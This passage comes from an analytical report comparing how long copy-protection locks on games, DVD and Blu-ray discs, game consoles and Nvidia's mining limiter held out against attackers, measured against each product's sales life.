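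The company also promised a technical answer to the bypasses. Irdeto's Butschek said that it would not reduce games' performance or require Denuvo to move deeper into the operating system. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* suggests that Denuvo could look for signs of a hypervisor, such as unusual delays in the processor's responses, or make games renew their licence online more often. The publisher 2K apparently chose online checks of some kind in April. Frequent renewal inconveniences paying customers at a time when the benefit of the lock has become less certain.

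In September 2026 Irdeto sued voices38, whom it still had to identify, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026). The suit almost immediately led DenuvOwO to announce that it was stopping, as Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026) reported later that month. In 2018 Denuvo had shut down a Bulgarian cracker called Voksi, but others soon took over. So few people can crack Denuvo that the time to break it depends heavily on who is active, and a lock can seem to grow stronger because one person has stopped. At the end of November voices38 was still anonymous. Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026) reports that no request for information had identified the cracker, and that the company planned to try internet providers and cryptocurrency services next.

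## DVD and Blu-ray, two disc formats broken early in their sales lives

Attackers have to crack each game protected by Denuvo separately, but every film on a disc format depends on the same locking system. They broke the first locks on DVD and Blu-ray when each format had shipped about 1% of the discs it would ship by the end of 2009. Judged by the platform window, both locks failed badly. DVD still became the studios' largest source of income, and its sales peaked about six years after the break. Blu-ray's designers expected breaks and made the lock replaceable on new discs, which gave some films weeks or months of protection even after the first break.

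### How a film earns its money

Studios sell the same film several times, first in cinemas, then on disc, then on pay television and finally on free television. Streaming has now taken over much of the role of the later stages. According to Princeton CITP, this order lets studios get the most money from the keenest fans early and collect whatever everyone else will pay later.

According to estimates in *Diagnosing the DVD Disappointment* (Coplan, 2006), the studios took in $45.6 billion worldwide in 2004. Home video, meaning tapes and discs, brought in 51% of that, cinemas 20% and television another 20%. Copying a disc can do little harm to cinema takings, because most of that money has come in before the disc is released. But the copy competes with the disc and with every later broadcast, so about 70% of the studios' revenue came from stages that a broken disc lock could affect.

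For a hit, the title window on disc is a tiny part of the format's platform window. According to British figures in Erotic Trade Only, the best-selling title of 2008 sold 3.1 million copies in its first week and 5.1 million by the end of the year, so the first week made up 61% of its sales that year. That title is an extreme case, and the figures leave out sales after 2008. When Princeton CITP guessed in 2007 that the value of protecting a disc fades over months, a reader replied that no title in Billboard's DVD top ten had been there for more than five weeks, and suggested a time constant of two or three weeks. That estimate may be too low, because a film can keep selling after it leaves the top ten.

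### One weak cipher for every DVD

DVD went on sale in Japan in late 1996 and in the United States in spring 1997. Its copy protection, the Content Scramble System (CSS), scrambled each film with a title key. The disc held the title key, encrypted with a disc key, and many copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. The licensing body gave every manufacturer its own player keys to build into its machines. A player used its key to decrypt the matching copy of the disc key, used the disc key to decrypt the title key, and then descrambled the film.

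DVD copy protection depended on licensing as much as on encryption. Intel's *CSS Licensing Requirements* (1997) explains that a company could get the algorithm and keys only if it accepted restrictions on how it designed and resold its products. Kaplan (2000), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, describes the result as a system of licensed players that could decrypt and play a film but not copy it.

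The cipher was weak even for its time. Its 40-bit keys allowed about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in under 13 days. The designers relied on keeping the method secret. In October 1999 three programmers, of whom only the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen is publicly known, released DeCSS, a free program that decrypted DVDs. Once the method was public, other people soon worked out more player keys. The licensing body could have left one leaked key off new discs, but one manufacturer's players would then have been unable to play them. Leaving off all the keys would have done the same to every licensed player. DeCSS therefore ended the protection of future DVDs as well as existing ones, about two and a half years after the American launch.

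### Less than one disc in a hundred

Widescreen Review's *DEG Year-End 2009 Home Entertainment Report* (2010) lists quarterly shipments to shops in the United States and Canada. The figures come from the Digital Entertainment Group, a trade association of studios and electronics makers.

| Year | DVDs shipped (millions) | Blu-ray discs shipped (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 5.5 | |
| 1998 | 25.1 | |
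| 1999 | 98.0 | |
| 2001 | 364.4 | |
| 2003 | 1,023.3 | |
| 2005 | 1,656.7 | |
| 2006 | 1,656.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007 | 1,646.0 | 18.0 |
| 2008 | 1,407.1 | 63.2 |
| 2009 | 1,196.4 | 94.8 |

By the end of September 1999, the last full month before DeCSS was released, the industry had shipped 84.6 million DVDs. By the end of 2009 it had shipped 11.46 billion. Of those, 0.7% shipped before the break, or 1.1% if the whole last quarter of 1999 counts as before the break. Both percentages are slightly too high as shares of lifetime shipments, since people kept buying DVDs after 2009.

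Under the rule proposed at the start of this comparison, the window ends when sales pass the halfway mark. For DVD, that was no earlier than February 2006, more than six years after DeCSS came out.

Revenue peaked at about the same time. Americans spent the most on buying and renting DVDs in 2006, $20.2 billion by the association's later figures. StorageNewsletter's *U.S. Blu-Ray Player Sales Approach Ten Million* (2009) gives a higher figure for that year, $24.1 billion, because the association later revised most of its DVD figures downwards. Both sets of figures peak in 2006. Sales without rentals peaked in 2005 at $16.3 billion, according to Dark Horizons' *Disc Sales Slump Hard As SVOD Explodes*.

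### Why the format prospered anyway

DVDs, like many consoles, sold well after their protection was broken, but those sales don't prove that the break was harmless. Americans spent about $140 billion on DVDs from 2000 to 2009. If copying took 5% of what they would otherwise have spent, the loss was about $7 billion. A loss of that size would be invisible in the sales curve of a product whose shipments were growing by about half each year. The question is why d, the share of later revenue lost to copying, stayed low enough for the format to thrive.

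The studios would probably begin their explanation with the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal in the United States to distribute tools for getting around a lock such as CSS. The studios' trade association used it almost immediately to demand that internet providers take DeCSS down, and according to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* these demands removed a considerable share of the known copies. In August 2000 the studios also won an order against defendants who had posted the program and linked to it. Anyone who really wanted DeCSS could still find it without much difficulty. The law had more effect on legitimate companies, which could not sell a household machine that copied DVDs, so people still had to copy them on a computer with a program from an obscure website.

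Slow connections also held back piracy at first. A single-layer DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, which takes nearly eight days to download over a 56-kilobit telephone modem, and a film compressed to the size of a CD takes 28 hours. At one megabit a second, the compressed film takes about an hour and a half, so this obstacle shrank quickly as homes got broadband. Shipments still grew by 48% in 2004 and stayed near their peak until 2007, which suggests that slow connections were not the main thing holding piracy back. Shipments fell by about 15% in 2008 and again in 2009. Piracy may have contributed, but the fall coincided with a recession and growing competition from digital sales and Blu-ray.

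Price and convenience explain more of the curve. Studios had once charged video shops up to $100 for a tape and expected the shops to rent it out. According to Coplan, they charged retailers $10 to $30 for a DVD and sold mainly to people who wanted to own the film. Players quickly became cheap and reached 70% of American homes with a television in about six years, half the time video recorders had taken. Disc prices also kept falling. Digital Trends' *Consumers Spent $22.8 Bln on DVDs in 2005* reports that the number of discs sold that year rose by 10% but revenue rose by only 5%, so the average price fell by nearly 5%.

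Coplan accepts that piracy probably contributed to the 2005 slowdown, which ended the boom, but attributes most of the slowdown to saturation, because by then most households that wanted a player had one. Coplan's paper also reports that households with a player bought an average of 25 discs in 1998 but only about 15 a year by early 2005. Copying could explain the fall, but the average would have fallen anyway as more people bought players, because the first buyers were probably the keenest on films.

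Critics soon cited DVD's success as evidence against formal models of locks. In *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, Ian G (2007) objected that the Princeton model seemed to assume that all revenue stops when a crack appears, which had not happened with DVD. The model in fact counts only the extra revenue that protection brings. A reader of the Princeton series made the objection more convincingly. By 2007, cracking a DVD player took no time at all, so the model valued CSS at zero, yet the studios evidently still thought it was worth having. The reader's explanation was that most people won't go to the hassle of assembling an illegal playback system at home when the disc is cheap and works.

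### Keys that the licensing body could replace

Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD both went on sale in 2006 and used AACS, the scheme that lets its authority blacklist leaked device keys. AACS replaced DVD's 40-bit cipher with a standard one whose 128-bit keys are too long to guess. Each disc carries a block of data that every approved player can use to calculate the key it needs. To blacklist a player, the authority issues a new block that makes that player calculate the wrong key.

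Attackers took keys from the players rather than breaking the cipher. Princeton CITP reports that WinDVD, a program for watching discs on a computer, left the title key in memory when a film ended. Keys for individual HD DVDs began to appear in December 2006, and keys for Blu-ray discs followed in January. Late that month, keys for 35 titles were available online and copies of films were spreading on file-sharing networks, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

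Blu-ray shipments reached 1.26 million discs by the end of 2006, 0.7% of the 177 million shipped by the end of 2009. Including January 2007 raises the share to about 1%. That is similar to DVD's share, but it overstates the early discs' part of Blu-ray's lifetime sales, because Blu-ray had not yet peaked in 2009 and DVD had. Dark Horizons reports that Blu-ray sales peaked at $2.37 billion in 2013 and were still $1.8 billion in 2018, which implies at least $10.8 billion over those six years. Even at $30 each, the discs shipped by the end of 2006 would have brought in only $38 million, less than 0.4% of lifetime revenue.

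Blu-ray never came close to DVD's sales. Competition from streaming is a better explanation than the early break, since DVD's copy protection was broken at nearly the same point in its sales life. *US home video spending posts second year of growth* (2014) reports that in 2013 Blu-ray sales rose by about 5% while sales of all discs fell by 8%, and spending on streaming subscriptions grew by 32%.

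The first AACS key belonging to a player, rather than to a single film, appeared online in February 2007. The authority's contracts entitled manufacturers to ninety days' notice before it blacklisted their keys, so the first discs to exclude the leaked key were not due in shops until May 22. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that on May 17, five days before the discs' official release, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that opened them. SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority blacklisted the first one. The authority would need another ninety days to respond.

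This went worse for the studios than the Princeton model had suggested. In January, the model's author had told a reader that attackers would seldom benefit from keeping several cracked players in reserve. In April, Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) predicted that attackers would need about three weeks to get keys from the newly updated software players, and argued that with so short a delay the authority might almost as well give up. SlySoft needed less time than that because it already had a key.

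Replacing keys also forced honest customers to update their players before new discs would work. One reader found a note in a Blu-ray box set saying that the player might need new software "to ensure the best possible viewing experience".

### The lock that would last ten years

Blu-ray had a second layer of copy protection, BD+, that HD DVD lacked. BD+ puts a small program on the disc, which runs on a simulated processor inside the player. The program can inspect the player's memory for signs of tampering and make the player prove its identity by signing a random message. Before pressing the disc, the studio also overwrites scattered pieces of the video with random data and hides the originals inside the program, which restores them during playback. Someone who has the AACS keys but can't run the program correctly gets a video with those pieces still corrupted.

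Licensing of BD+ began on June 28, 2007. Less than two weeks later, Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* (2007) reported a prediction by Richard Doherty, a media analyst at Envisioneering Group, that BD+ "won't likely be breached for 10 years". Doherty added that a breach would affect only one film and one player. Slashdot took the quotation from a forum post about a magazine article, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the prediction is specific enough to test.

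SlySoft had partly succeeded by November. The first BD+ programs did not check whether AACS was still in place, so people could play a copied disc from their hard drive with one version of a playback program, but they could not convert the film or burn it to a new disc. BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?* notes that users had trouble with *Live Free or Die Hard*, *Spider-Man 3* and three other films, which together made up most of the BD+ titles then on sale.

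The full break came in March 2008, when SlySoft's software removed BD+ from every title released by then. This was eight months after Doherty predicted that BD+ would last ten years. The prediction that a break would affect only one film was also wrong, although SlySoft's break didn't automatically extend to films released later.

By the end of that month, Blu-ray had shipped 28 million discs, 16% of its total up to 2009. This is the most favorable figure for BD+, since many of those discs used only AACS.

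Even before BD+ was fully broken, it could not keep a film off the internet if another version was easier to copy. When asked in January 2008 how 20th Century Fox's high-definition films had got online, a representative of the studio pointed to HD DVDs sold in Europe.

### Weeks of protection for single films

After March 2008, BD+ is best judged by how long a new program protected the films that carried it. Studios could put a different program on each disc without changing anyone's player, and SlySoft then had to work out the new version. Digital TV News quotes Macrovision, which bought BD+ in late 2007, describing the technology's ability to respond to new threats as a critical advantage.

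| New keys or program | Copying software caught up | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement AACS keys, on discs due May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | none |
| First BD+ programs, autumn 2007 | March 2008 | about five months |
| Revised BD+, on *Jumper*, mid-2008 | later in 2008 | several months |
| Further versions, early November 2008 | December 29, 2008 | about eight weeks |
| Fourth version, found on *Australia* on February 13, 2009 | March 19, 2009 | 34 days |

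The last delay was longer for some films. SlySoft's March 19 update worked on *Australia*, but *Slumdog Millionaire* and *Marley & Me* required later updates.

The value of a 34-day delay depends on how fast a film's sales fade. With the reader's time constant set at three weeks, a film earns 80% of its disc revenue in the first 34 days. With a constant of three months, it earns 31%. If copying takes an illustrative 20% of later revenue, the break costs 4% of disc revenue with the shorter constant and 14% with the longer one. Eight weeks of protection would cover 93% of disc revenue with the shorter constant and 46% with the longer one. These figures assume that the delay began on the film's release day, but the dates in the table run from when users noticed the new program, which may have been somewhat before or after that day.

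So a lock that had failed for the format could still succeed for a particular film, at least if the reader was right about how quickly discs stop selling. This required the studios to keep working on new programs, and the delays suggest that SlySoft was getting faster. A second program, MakeMKV, could handle every existing BD+ disc by October 2009, and free software for decrypting BD+ came out in December 2013.

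The calculation still overstates the benefit of BD+, because most films also came out on DVD. Anyone satisfied with DVD quality could copy that version on the first day, so BD+ protected only the sales that depended on Blu-ray's better picture.

### What the studios wanted from the locks

The studios and licensing bodies don't seem to have said publicly how many months a disc lock should last. Their statements about its purpose are less consistent than the makers' statements about Denuvo.

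One aim was to discourage ordinary people from copying discs at home. Intel wrote in a 1997 paper that film owners were reluctant to adopt DVD until there were reasonable measures against casual copying. According to Manifest Technology, the industry knew it could not stop all copying and wanted a "speed bump". About eighteen months before Blu-ray went on sale, Faultline (2004) reported in *Cryptography Research wants piracy speed bump on HD DVDs* that the designers of BD+ used the same term for high-definition discs. By this standard, CSS did reasonably well even after 1999, since most people never learned to copy a DVD.

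The backers of AACS sounded more ambitious. Before its launch, IEEE Spectrum reported that they were betting on it to finally thwart unauthorized copying. Michael Ripley, who led the alliance's technical group, said they "wouldn't be investing our time otherwise". AACS failed to prevent unauthorized copying.

The studios also wanted enough reassurance to release their films at all, and copy protection can provide that before anyone has tested it. BD+ Technologies (2007) quotes Mike Dunn of Fox saying that BD+ was "a key factor in our decision to publish on the format", and Lionsgate's president gave a similar reason. On this view, CSS had largely served its purpose by October 1999, because the studios had already committed to DVD and had little reason to withdraw from a format that was selling so well. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD on February 19, 2008, and SlySoft announced its full break of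 BD+ on March 3. BD+ had lasted just long enough to help Blu-ray win over studios, though the licensor's press release is not neutral evidence of how much it mattered to them.

Ultra HD Blu-ray, the format for 4K televisions, began in 2016 with a similar commitment. Warner Bros. and 20th Century Fox promised 100 films that year, with new blockbusters to be released on the same day as the DVD and ordinary Blu-ray versions, according to Fortune (2016). The format uses a stricter version of AACS, but decrypted copies of its films were circulating by 2017. Its platform window is still open, though in a much smaller market. American sales of all discs fell below $1 billion in 2024, according to Luminate's *Is DVD the New Vinyl?* (2026), and discs made up only 1.4% of home video revenue in 2025. Sales of 4K discs to collectors rose that year, according to Diverse Tech Geek. Collectors want the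 disc itself, so free copies of the films probably replace few of these sales.

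## Game consoles and the length of a generation

A console maker, like the backers of a disc format, needs one lock to protect every title for years. Its platform window is the console's generation, which runs from launch until a successor takes over and has recently lasted between four and eight years. Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its start-up code until March 2026, more than five years after its successor arrived. The lock on Nintendo's Switch was broken after about fourteen months, but the Switch still became one of the best-selling consoles ever made.

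### Why the window lasts a generation

Makers that sell a console below cost have to wait for game sales to recover the money. In *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, Huang (2002), an MIT researcher who had just extracted the original Xbox's secret key, estimated that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on every console. It made about $7 on each game from another publisher and three to four times as much on its own games. Huang concluded that an owner had to buy about 20 games before Microsoft broke even. That number looks slightly high. If a third of the games were Microsoft's own, as Huang assumed, the average game earned $12 to $14, and 14 to 17 games would cover a $200 loss.

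Someone who buys five games a year takes four years to buy 20. The Xbox came out in November 2001 and the Xbox 360 replaced it in November 2005, so at that rate even a customer who bought an Xbox on the first day would barely have bought the 20 games needed to pay it off before the successor arrived.

Huang also suggested that the lock only had to deter copying well enough for owners to buy $1,000 of games, or $200 of online services, over the console's lifetime. This is the window standard expressed in dollars per console. Huang was an outsider inferring what Microsoft needed, and Microsoft had not announced such a target.

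Console makers usually publish unit sales, but game revenue arrives later than hardware sales. Suppose a maker sells consoles at a steady rate for six years, and each owner spends evenly on games for four years after buying one. When the maker has sold half the consoles, it has collected only 19% of the game revenue. The real gap is probably smaller, since the first buyers tend to be the keenest and many people buy several games along with the console. Even so, the share of units sold before a lock is broken will usually overstate the share of game revenue collected by then, and so how well the lock worked.

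A new console ends its predecessor's commercial window because publishers move their new games to it and it has new hardware restrictions. This transition is less complete than it used to be. The Xbox Series consoles, which replaced the Xbox One in November 2020, also run most Xbox One games, so breaking the restrictions on the older console can expose games that are still on sale for the newer one.

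### What the Xbox One had to withstand

Tony Chen spent a decade on Microsoft's online gaming service before moving to console security in 2011, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. His new job was to prevent piracy and cheating, both of which the console's owner might want to do. 3mdeb's notes on Chen's 2019 talk compare the task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory that opens easily for anyone with the right key. Microsoft had to plan for physical attacks because an owner might save hundreds of dollars by soldering wires to the console.

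The designers could trust the main processor because its circuits, at 28 nanometres, were too small to alter at a reasonable price. They didn't try to keep out someone willing to spend thousands of dollars on the analysis tools that chip manufacturers use. That limit fits Microsoft's $600 target for the cost of a hack. Neither 3mdeb's notes nor Chen's abstract gives a number of years.

Designers can set a target for the cost of an attack more easily than for the time until one succeeds, because they can estimate the price of equipment but can't predict when somebody will think of a new attack. But the target has to be what each owner pays to bypass the restriction, since a modchip maker may sell the first attacker's expensive discovery cheaply.

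A separate security processor inside the main chip runs the chain of start-up checks. It also permanently blows fuses to stop an owner from returning to an older software version with known flaws. The upper layers of the system can also be replaced. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that announced the break, explains that the keys change with the software, so someone who breaks one version can't use it to decrypt later updates and games. Blu-ray's designers wanted something similar when they made their lock renewable.

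Microsoft could not replace the boot ROM, the first code the Xbox One runs, because it is part of the silicon. The designers therefore kept it small, at about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. They also added random delays and duplicate checks in case an attacker tried to disturb the chip while it was running.

Chen said that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without a crack, and that this had no precedent. The claim seems to have been right for the Xbox One but was wrong for the PlayStation 4. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes several published attacks that took control of a PlayStation 4 after it had started normally. By early 2018, people were already running copied games on PlayStation 4s with old system software. Prado knows of no public break of the console's start-up hardware,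 but Chen's claim was about piracy and cheating, which don't require one.

### The break of March 2026

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented the first public break of the Xbox One's boot ROM at the RE//verse conference, a little over twelve years and three months after the console's launch. His attack uses voltage fault injection, which disturbs a chip's power supply to make the chip malfunction. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the attack gives control of every level of the system and lets the attacker decrypt games. Microsoft can't repair the affected consoles with an update.

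A stricter reading of "public break" would put the date in 2024, more than ten years after the Xbox One's release. Prado notes that researchers that year published a way to access part of the operating system on both the Xbox One and the Xbox Series. A commenter on Hacker News recalls using an earlier exploit, Collateral Damage, to copy games off the Xbox One, and says friends then got the console's edition of *Minecraft* running on a PC.

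The choice of date doesn't affect the share of consoles sold before the break. Microsoft had stopped making Xbox Ones by the end of 2020, so essentially all of them had been made before either break. The lifetime total is uncertain because Microsoft stopped publishing unit sales in 2015.

The 2026 attack works on early hardware, so it also affects fewer consoles than its headlines suggest. Weston's (2018) Microsoft slides, *Hardening With Hardware*, list protection against this kind of attack among the features of the Xbox One X, a later model from 2017. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the method impractical for widespread use. A commenter on Hacker News thought ordinary owners would need somebody to turn it into a modchip and distribute it illegally. None of these accounts mentions a cheap version, so Microsoft's target of $600 per owner may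 still hold despite the attack.

### Did anyone want to break it?

The Xbox One's twelve years without being hacked are impressive only if capable people were trying to hack it. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that few people bothered, though this blog post confuses the name of the attack with the name of the attacker. Most of the console's games were also on PC, where pirates could get them more easily. Microsoft also sold access to a developer mode for $19, which let owners run home-made programs, including emulators of older consoles, without breaking the console's security.

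Developer mode addressed a mistake from the first Xbox. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* explains that Microsoft used a single lock to keep out Linux, home-made software and copied games. This gave three groups a reason to attack it, and pirates could use the work of hobbyists who had no interest in piracy. Developer mode gave many of those hobbyists a legal way to get what they wanted. The Hacker News commenter who mentioned modchips also remembered a Microsoft developer calling the mode an intentional deterrent. If that memory is accurate, the low motive to attack the console was partly a result of the design.

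The PlayStation 3 offers some support for this. Sony originally let owners install Linux. One commenter believes this considerably delayed the break in the console's security, partly because many of the early attackers started from Linux and spent years on the best-defended part of the system when an easier way in existed. Sony withdrew the Linux option in April 2010, and methods for playing copied games appeared later that year. But a hacker had already announced a partial break that January, so the withdrawal can't fully explain the timing.

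Microsoft opened developer mode on ordinary Xbox One consoles only in 2016, the year it also began routinely releasing its new games on Windows. Neither change can explain much about why the lock held for the first two and a half years, which weakens the claim that nobody cared about breaking it. The blog post is also wrong that every Microsoft game is on Windows, since *Halo 5*, one of the biggest, was never fully released there.

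People who followed the console-hacking scene disagree about how hard hackers tried to break into the Xbox One. One commenter said the hackers who had "thoroughly destroyed" the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor but were "just outgunned". Another suspected that hackers who claimed not to care were excusing their failure. Both comments are anonymous, but TweakTown also reports numerous failed attempts over the years.

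The PlayStation 4 is the best available comparison for the Xbox One. It came out the same month, also used a processor designed with AMD, and sold more than twice as many units, so pirates had a better reason to attack it. They got into its software repeatedly, but nobody is known to have broken its boot hardware. That suggests the boot hardware of both consoles was hard to break however strong the motive, and that a shortage of attackers may have helped protect the Xbox One's software. I would treat the Xbox One's twelve years as what a very good design achieved against a modest number of attackers, and would expect the same design to last less time if it protected something more valuable.

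### Three consoles broken sooner

The original Xbox also had hidden start-up code, but the code travelled to the processor over a connection that Microsoft had not encrypted. Huang read it there and recovered the secret key by mid-2002, about seven months after launch. He estimated that a redesigned version of the circuit board needed for this would cost $50 to $100 to make. Every Xbox contained the same key, so extracting it once was enough for all of them. Attackers later found errors in how several approved games read their saved files, which let owners unlock a console without adding any hardware.

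Sony avoided that weakness in the PlayStation 3 by signing programs with a private key that never left the company. The signature scheme turns a program into a number h and combines it with the private key x and another secret number k, which has to be new each time. The signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k, and the second is

s = (h + r·x) / k,

where all the arithmetic is modulo a large public number. Sony used the same k for every signature. Two signed programs therefore gave

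s₁·k = h₁ + r·x and s₂·k = h₂ + r·x.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes x and leaves k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂). Putting k back into either equation gives x, Sony's secret key.

The group fail0verflow presented this in December 2010, and the hacker George Hotz then published a signing key that let anyone sign a program as if they were Sony. Prado reports that Sony sued and later settled, but could not easily cancel the key because consoles already in people's homes relied on it. A USB device that let owners play copied games had gone on sale in August 2010, but Sony could block it with an update.

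The read-only start-up code of the Switch's Nvidia processor had a programming error, which a team including Kate Temkin disclosed in April 2018. Nintendo couldn't correct the code in consoles it had already sold, and had to wait for a revised processor.

The table uses rounded unit figures from the makers' reports. The Xbox and Switch figures are for the end of the quarter closest to each console's break.

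| Console | Launch | Public break | Successor | Units before the break | Share of lifetime units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | mid-2002 | November 2005 | 4 million of 24 million | about 16% |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | November 2013 | 48 million of 87 million | about 55% |
| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | June 2025 | 18 million of over 150 million | under 12% |
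| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | November 2020 | all | about 100% |

The result for the PlayStation 3 depends on which break is counted. Sony had shipped about 42 million consoles by the end of September 2010, slightly less than half of the eventual total, and 48 million by the end of December. Shipments therefore passed the halfway mark between the arrival of the USB device and fail0verflow's presentation. Game revenue probably reached its halfway point later.

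### How the Switch sold so well without a lasting lock

Nintendo sold more than 130 million Switches after the break. As with DVD's growth after DeCSS, this doesn't show that copying did no harm. If revenue roughly tracked units sold, 88% of the Switch's lifetime revenue came after the break. Losing 5% of that to copying would have reduced the lifetime total by 4.4%, and losing 20% would have reduced it by 17.6%. Even with the larger loss, the Switch would have been among the most successful consoles ever.

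The break applied only to consoles with the original processor. Nintendo had sold about 37 million Switches by the middle of 2019, shortly before it introduced the revised chip, so at most a quarter of all Switches had the error. Modchips later opened newer consoles too, but owners had to have a board soldered in. Makers also ban modified consoles from online services. Prado gives the example of the PlayStation 4, where owners of modified consoles lose access to Sony's network, and thinks this loss outweighs any benefit of modification for people who value online play. Nintendo had also said before launch that it wouldn't sell the Switch at a loss, so it could make money even on a console whose owner never bought a game.

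Replacing the chip protected the consoles better than it protected the games. One vulnerable Switch was enough to copy a new game, and anyone with a suitable PC could then play the copy on an emulator. According to TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026), big Switch games often reached emulators almost as soon as they went on sale. Pirates had the games and a strong motive, but most players still paid. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, gives much the same reason as the one given earlier for DVDs, which is that the vast majority of people don't have the time or patience to jailbreak a console (remove its restrictions).

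The usual counterexample is Sega, which 3mdeb's notes cite as proof that piracy can threaten a company's existence. Hobbyists got Sega's Dreamcast to start software from ordinary recordable CDs without a modchip or soldering, so copying could well have taken a larger share of later revenue than it did from the Switch. Sega stopped making the Dreamcast in 2001, less than three years after launch. But Sega was already in financial trouble and facing the PlayStation 2, so it is hard to tell how much piracy contributed to the failure.

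### Console locks in late 2026

The PlayStation 5 was almost six years old when its lock failed for most owners. Earlier public attacks, including one on its hypervisor, worked only on particular versions of the system software. At the end of September 2026, hackers released a jailbreak called Relapse that worked on almost every version except the newest. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that the jailbreak took less than a minute, that most new consoles in shops were vulnerable, and that *Marvel's Wolverine*, released two weeks earlier, seemed to be playable without paying for it. By then, Sony had sold nearly 98 million PlayStation 5s, and the generation isn't over.

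Barr says the hacking effort became "supercharged" after Sony announced it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. So a maker can't assume that the motive to break a console will fade as it ages.

Sony has responded by defending individual games. A new release can require the latest system software, so anyone who keeps an old version to use a jailbreak may be unable to play it. The most important release was *Grand Theft Auto VI* in November. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) reports that hackers got partway into update 14.20 within hours of its release on October 21. Sony issued two more updates before the game came out and made the second, on November 18, compulsory for playing it. A fourth followed on December 3, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026), which adds that the known jailbreaks reportedly worked only on older versions.

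If that is right, the compulsory version went unbroken for at least its first 15 days. On the sales curve reconstructed for Denuvo games, a title earns about 38% of its revenue in that time, though a console game of this size may sell faster. The delay may end soon. In late November, a hacker whom Sony had paid $50,000 for reporting an earlier flaw claimed to have a finished jailbreak for the compulsory version. The hacker promised to release it if Sony hadn't fixed the flaw it uses by January 1, according to GamesRadar+'s *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak*.

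The first public jailbreak of the Switch 2 came on October 22, 2026, more than sixteen months after launch. Sammy Hajhamid, a security researcher, made it in about two weeks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hajhamid connected the console so that Codex could send it commands and see the screen, and added a motorized device that pressed the power button whenever Codex crashed the console. The jailbreak had to be repeated after every restart. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, says that it could not run copied games. But it did let people copy games off the console, which is how the original Switch's games had reached emulators.

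Nintendo patched the vulnerability on November 10, after 19 days (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*). It could do so because the flaw was in software, unlike the one in the first Switch. Earlier in the year, a Hacker News commenter had predicted that the Switch 2 would remain uncracked until 2035. Another expected any exploits to be short-lived, which has been the more accurate forecast so far.

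Hajhamid's two-week attack also makes the older times to break a less reliable guide. Small groups of people, often working in their spare time, broke the earlier consoles, whereas an AI agent can test a console day and night. The attack still needed a skilled researcher to set up the equipment and change the agent's goals when its first way in proved to be of little use.

The Xbox Series has seen the least hacking. The 2024 attack reached part of its operating system, but in October 2026 Barr still described Xbox jailbreaks as a future possibility. Barr thinks Microsoft has less to fear from piracy than Sony does. Microsoft plans to combine PC and Xbox games in its next console, Project Helix, and publishers already have to protect their PC games one at a time.

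## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 the chip designer Nvidia began selling a graphics card that ran games at full speed but mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. In May it extended the limit, which it named Lite Hash Rate (LHR), to most of its other new cards. This is the commercial lock most similar to a lock on an AI chip, because a chip maker restricted one kind of computation on its own processors. Miners recovered part of the lost speed on the newly limited cards within three months and all of it within a year. About four months later Ethereum stopped using miners, so the limit was no longer needed. Nvidia doesn't seem to have said how long it needed the limit to work, so it is unclear whether it lasted long enough.

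### How the limit worked

Until September 2022, Ethereum relied on miners to add entries to its public ledger. Their computers competed to find a code that the network would accept, and the winner earned Ether, its currency. A graphics card's hash rate is the number of attempts it can make per second. Miners usually worked in pools that shared rewards according to hash rate, so a card that ran at half speed earned half as much.

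Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. It published few technical details. Smith (2021) wrote in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because it consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, which games and most other calculations don't do. Smith hadn't seen the limit affect anything else on the RTX 3060.

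A driver is a file on the owner's computer, so the obvious attack was to edit it. Nvidia guarded against this by digitally signing both the driver and the card's firmware, much as console makers do. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* (2021) quotes Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware that would stop anyone removing the limit.

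### What Nvidia wanted from it

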